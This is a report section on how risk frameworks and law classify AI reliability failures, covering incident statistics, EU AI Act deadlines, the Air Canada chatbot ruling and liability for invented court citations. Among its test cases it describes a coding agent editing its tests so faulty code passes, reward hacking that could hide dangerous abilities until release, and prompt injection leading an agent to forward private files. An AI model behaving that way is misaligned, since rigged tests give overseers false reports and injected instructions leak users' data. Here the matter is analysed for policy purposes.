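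A second AI system can check the first one's work without getting bored, but it may make the same errors. Wu and colleagues found that scores improved by 2.6 percentage points more when a model reviewed another model's answer than when it reviewed its own. The choice of final reviewer mattered even more, and some combinations of models did worse than the best model alone.

A hospital can measure how well its review works by planting known errors in training cases and counting how many staff catch. If staff missed 58 of 100 wrong doses, the same rate at which the Kenyan clinicians missed harmful advice, the hospital would know not to connect the model to a pump without a hard limit on the dose.

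## How risk frameworks and law place reliability

Risk frameworks and laws sort AI failures into categories. The category can determine which team investigates a failure, which statistics include it, and whether anyone has a legal duty to prevent it. For example, a speech recognition program for emergency calls might make more errors with one accent than with others, and its operator could treat this as an accuracy problem or as discrimination.

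### Four schemes

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. One is "valid and reliable", and the others cover safety, fairness, privacy, security and resilience, openness and accountability, and whether people can understand the system's outputs. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of its intended use. NIST calls "valid and reliable" a necessary condition of trustworthiness, and its diagram shows it as the base for the other characteristics. For example, a secure and transparent hiring program is still undesirable if its assessments are wrong.

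On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the framework's successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the current US administration's term for all AI. The part on fairness may be the most likely to change, because the White House told NIST in a July 2025 plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

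The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs. It divides malfunctions into reliability problems and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Reliability here means the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends. Documented reliability problems include false statements, basic reasoning mistakes, failures on unfamiliar inputs, mistakes in using tools, and conflicts between agents.

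The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* describes a database of more than 1,700 risks, which researchers extracted from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted into 24 subdomains. Unreliability fits best in subdomain 7.3, "lack of capability or robustness", which covers systems that fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions. Separate subdomains cover false information (3.1) and AI that pursues goals that conflict with human goals (7.1).

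The EU's AI Act is the only one of the four with legal force. Its main provision on reliability, the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their lifecycle. The article doesn't use the word "reliability". High-risk systems include those for certain sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and some that are part of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices.

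### Five test cases

Five failures show where the boundaries lie:

- A legal research assistant invents a court decision.
- The emergency-call program misunderstands one group of callers more often than others.
- A server outage stops that program for two hours.
- Instructions hidden in an email make an agent forward private files (prompt injection).
- A coding agent edits its tests so that a faulty program passes.

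The schemes mention some of these by name. The other entries in the table apply the schemes' definitions.

| Case | NIST | International AI Safety Report | MIT | EU AI Act, if the system is high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Valid and reliable | Reliability | 3.1 False or misleading information | Article 15, accuracy |
| Worse accuracy for one group | Fair; also valid and reliable | Mostly out of scope | 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Article 10, bias; also Article 15, accuracy |
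| Server outage | Secure and resilient; also valid and reliable | No clear place | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Article 15, robustness |
| Prompt injection | Secure and resilient | Attack | 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Article 15, cybersecurity |
| Agent that cheats | Valid and reliable, if the requirements cover its methods | Between reliability and loss of control | 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals | No clear place |

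The schemes are most alike in how they treat prompt injection, which all four keep separate from ordinary failures. Bengio and colleagues confine it to a separate box in their chapter on reliability and discuss it further under cyberattacks. Article 15 has a separate paragraph on attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's vulnerabilities. In November 2026, NIST (2026) also published a draft report on attacks on AI agents and how to limit them.

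The separation is less useful just after something has gone wrong. A company whose agent has forwarded private files may not know for days whether someone attacked the agent or it misread an instruction, but the company has to stop the leak either way. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 400 people in May, covers attacks together with harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

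Two of the schemes treat an outage as an ordinary engineering problem. NIST calls a system resilient if it can withstand unexpected events or "degrade safely and gracefully", and Article 15 suggests backup or fail-safe plans. Bengio and colleagues' definition of reliability would also cover an outage, but they list only mistakes made by a running system. A buyer who used only their list could end up with an accurate emergency-call program and no plan for an outage.

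### Where the schemes disagree

The schemes differ more in how they treat unequal accuracy. Suppose the emergency-call program understands 97% of calls from the 90% of callers with common accents, and 77% of calls from everyone else. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 77 = 95%. Article 15 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and the provider could truthfully declare 95%. NIST suggests that developers may also break results down by data segment, which would reveal the 77% accuracy for the other callers.

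The duty to look for such a gap comes mainly from Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to detect and correct certain biases. To do this, they may need sensitive personal data, such as callers' ethnic origin. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, extends an existing permission to process such data for this purpose. The permission now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems, where the processing is strictly necessary. An operator that treated the gap only as an accuracy problem might never collect the data needed to detect it.

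The 2026 International AI Safety Report leaves bias out of its scope, although the 2025 edition covered it. The 2026 report still gives "inaccurate and biased medical information" as an example of unreliability.

Cheating is the hardest case to place. The MIT scheme lists reward hacking as a source of misaligned behaviour. Bengio and colleagues also discuss it under loss of control, because a model that exploits loopholes in its tests could hide a dangerous ability until after release. But they distinguish loss of control from present cases of AI behaving in unintended ways, and refer readers to the chapter on reliability for those. A coding agent that edits its tests today seems to belong under both reliability and loss of control.

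Article 15 of the EU AI Act has a gap when an AI agent rigs its own test. Its paragraph on tampering concerns third parties, and the agent is not one. Its paragraph on "errors, faults or inconsistencies" could cover cheating, but seems to be written for breakdowns. A regulator might do better to rely on the duty to declare accuracy, because a figure from a rigged test would be false.

MIT's separate category for false information matters mainly for statistics. An AI legal assistant that invents a court decision could cause a client the same loss as one that misapplies a real decision, but a statistician using the MIT scheme might count the two errors in different categories.

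### What the incident counts show

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses involving AI, uses a version of the MIT scheme. In July 2026 it had 988 classified incidents. These were the five largest subdomains.

| Subdomain | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 253 | 26% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 193 | 20% |
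| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 115 | 12% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 105 | 11% |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 84 | 9% |

Lack of capability or robustness is the largest group, with 253 incidents, or about a quarter of all those classified. The International AI Safety Report's idea of reliability would suggest adding false information, which raises the total to 358, or 36%. Unreliability's share of incidents therefore depends on the choice of scheme.

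Subdomain 7.3 accounts for 253 of the 261 incidents in its domain. The other 8 cover the rest of the domain, including AI pursuing its own goals. This low count is weak evidence that misaligned behaviour is rare, because it depends on how ambiguous cases are classified. The deletion of Jason Lemkin's database, for example, could count as a lack of capability or as a conflict with the user's goals.

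Simon Mylius used software to assign the labels, so some are probably wrong. A more serious limitation is that the database contains only what people noticed and submitted. Suppose people report one AI scam in 10 but only one chatbot mistake in 1,000. The 193 fraud incidents would then represent about 1,900 real ones, and the 253 capability failures would represent 253,000. There would be about 130 capability failures for every fraud incident, rather than the 1.3 in the database. Like the collection of complaints about AI agents described earlier, the database can't be used to measure how often failures happen. It is better suited to finding examples of what can go wrong.

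### What Article 15 requires, and when

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical thresholds. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise when they interact with people or other systems. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

The article also requires high-risk systems to "perform consistently" in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. This seems to mean that the level of performance must not decline, and it may not require the same result from the same request. Agent B in the earlier example had a 60% chance of solving each task on every attempt, so its performance is steady at 60% even though its answers to any one customer vary. If this reading of the article is right, a recruitment program could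 reject an applicant one day, accept an identical application the next, and still comply, provided its overall accuracy was high enough.

Developers of systems that keep learning after release also have to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased outputs. For example, if a recruitment program learns from a record of past hires that includes its own recommendations, an early bias can reinforce itself.

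None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in June the European Parliament and Council agreed an amendment that postpones that date. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Systems | New date |
|---|---|
| Listed sensitive uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
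| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could sell a recruitment program in November 2027 and never have to meet Article 15, as long as it didn't change the design significantly. Lawyers will probably argue about whether replacing the language model inside such a program counts as a significant change. If it does, few providers will stay exempt for long, since most update their models often. For machinery, such as warehouse robots, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

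One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. These standards matter because Article 15 is so general. Once the European Commission has reviewed a harmonised standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the first such standards are expected in 2026, and the review comes after that.

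Progress on the standards is uneven. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a 2026 standard for quality management systems as published, but the one on risk management is still in development. The site's earlier list includes prEN 18229-2, a planned standard on accuracy and robustness that would matter most for Article 15, but it is not among the major published standards on the newer list. *prEN 18282*, a draft from the AI cybersecurity working group of the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, is planned for publication on 12 January 2027. Until an accuracy standard exists, each provider has to work out what "appropriate" means and defend its answer to a regulator.

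Most of the failures in this report would remain outside Article 15 even with good standards. An explanatory note in the amendment clarifies that an AI system has no "safety function" if its provider intends it only for user assistance, service efficiency or convenience. The Act's list of sensitive uses covers tools that help judges research the law but not those that help private lawyers. An airline's refund chatbot would probably not be high-risk either. Customers who receive wrong answers from such systems must rely on consumer protection, contract law or the law of negligence.

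### The Air Canada ruling

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) applied the law of negligence to a chatbot's advice about bereavement fares. Jake Moffatt bought last-minute flights between Vancouver and Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot had told Moffatt it was possible to claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline later admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

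Christopher Rivers decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. He treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was selling Moffatt a service |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own web page |
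| Air Canada made the statement negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | A customer has no reason to know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown last-minute at the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website, and that the company is responsible for everything on it.

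The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to the page with the correct policy. Rivers said that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. A general warning like the one on New York's chatbot might make a customer's reliance less reasonable, but the ruling doesn't discuss one. Air Canada's last defence, based on its contract terms, failed because the airline never supplied them.

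Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02. The damages should have been C$20 higher, because the ruling contains two addition errors of C$10 each. The fares, charges and taxes that Rivers lists add up to C$1,640.36 for the tickets Moffatt bought and C$969.48 at the bereavement rate, a difference of C$670.88.

The well-known Air Canada ruling is a limited precedent for AI. Decisions of a small-claims tribunal do not bind other courts. Bengio and colleagues list the case as an AI hallucination, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI. This matters little to the result, because Rivers saw no difference between a chatbot and an ordinary web page.

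An airline can check every sentence on a fixed page but not every reply a language model might give, and this difference matters for negligence. A company in a later case could present test results, such as 3,000 realistic conversations without a false promise, which would indicate a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. Rivers did not have to decide whether that would amount to reasonable care. If a court decided that it did, the customer who received the one bad answer would bear the loss. A court could instead hold companies to whatever their chatbots promise, and then the airline would pay however careful it had been. This rule seems fairer for promises about price, since the airline chose to use the chatbot and can spread the cost over all its customers.

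Even a rule that favours customers gives companies only a weak reason to improve. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a year and makes a false promise in one of every 1,000, each costing the customer C$650. Customers lose C$650,000 in total. If only 2% of the affected customers pursue a claim, the company pays C$13,000 and the rest lose the other C$637,000. Moffatt's claim took 15 months from the first refund request to the ruling, so a low rate of claims is plausible.

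### Invented citations in court

When an AI system invents a court decision, courts usually hold the person who filed it responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Such incidents have since become common. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 decisions from around the world that dealt with invented material of this kind. Some involve people who represented themselves, and not every case ended in a penalty.

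These decisions punished lawyers for trusting a chatbot, while the Air Canada ruling excused Moffatt for doing so, because they had different duties to check what it told them. Moffatt was a customer asking a company about its own prices. A lawyer who signs a brief vouches for its contents to the court and can look up each case in a legal database, usually within minutes. The loss from the same false statement can therefore fall on the company that supplied the chatbot or on the professional who used it.

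Sanctions give lawyers a strong reason to check citations but put little pressure on the developers whose models invent them. They work best on errors that are easy to prove. Opposing lawyers can quickly show that a case doesn't exist, but will find it harder to show that an AI system wrote a weak argument from real cases. A client who lost because of such an argument might never know.

### Claims against the maker

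A person injured by faulty AI in the EU may soon have an easier claim against its maker. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety people are entitled to expect.

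The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. A patient who received ten times the right dose from a faulty pump controller could claim under it, while someone in Moffatt's position could not. European law holds the maker liable without fault for some safety failures, but leaves most ordinary wrong answers to contract and negligence law. The Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

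Agents make it harder to decide who should pay. Bengio and colleagues call liability for harm by AI agents an open problem for policymakers, particularly when several agents work together and nobody can tell when or how the failure occurred. Suppose an airline uses five agents from different suppliers to handle a claim, and the customer is refunded C$400 too little. The customer can claim against the airline without knowing which agent was at fault. To recover the money from a supplier, the airline would need a record of what each agent received and passed on, and contracts specifying what each agent had to get right.
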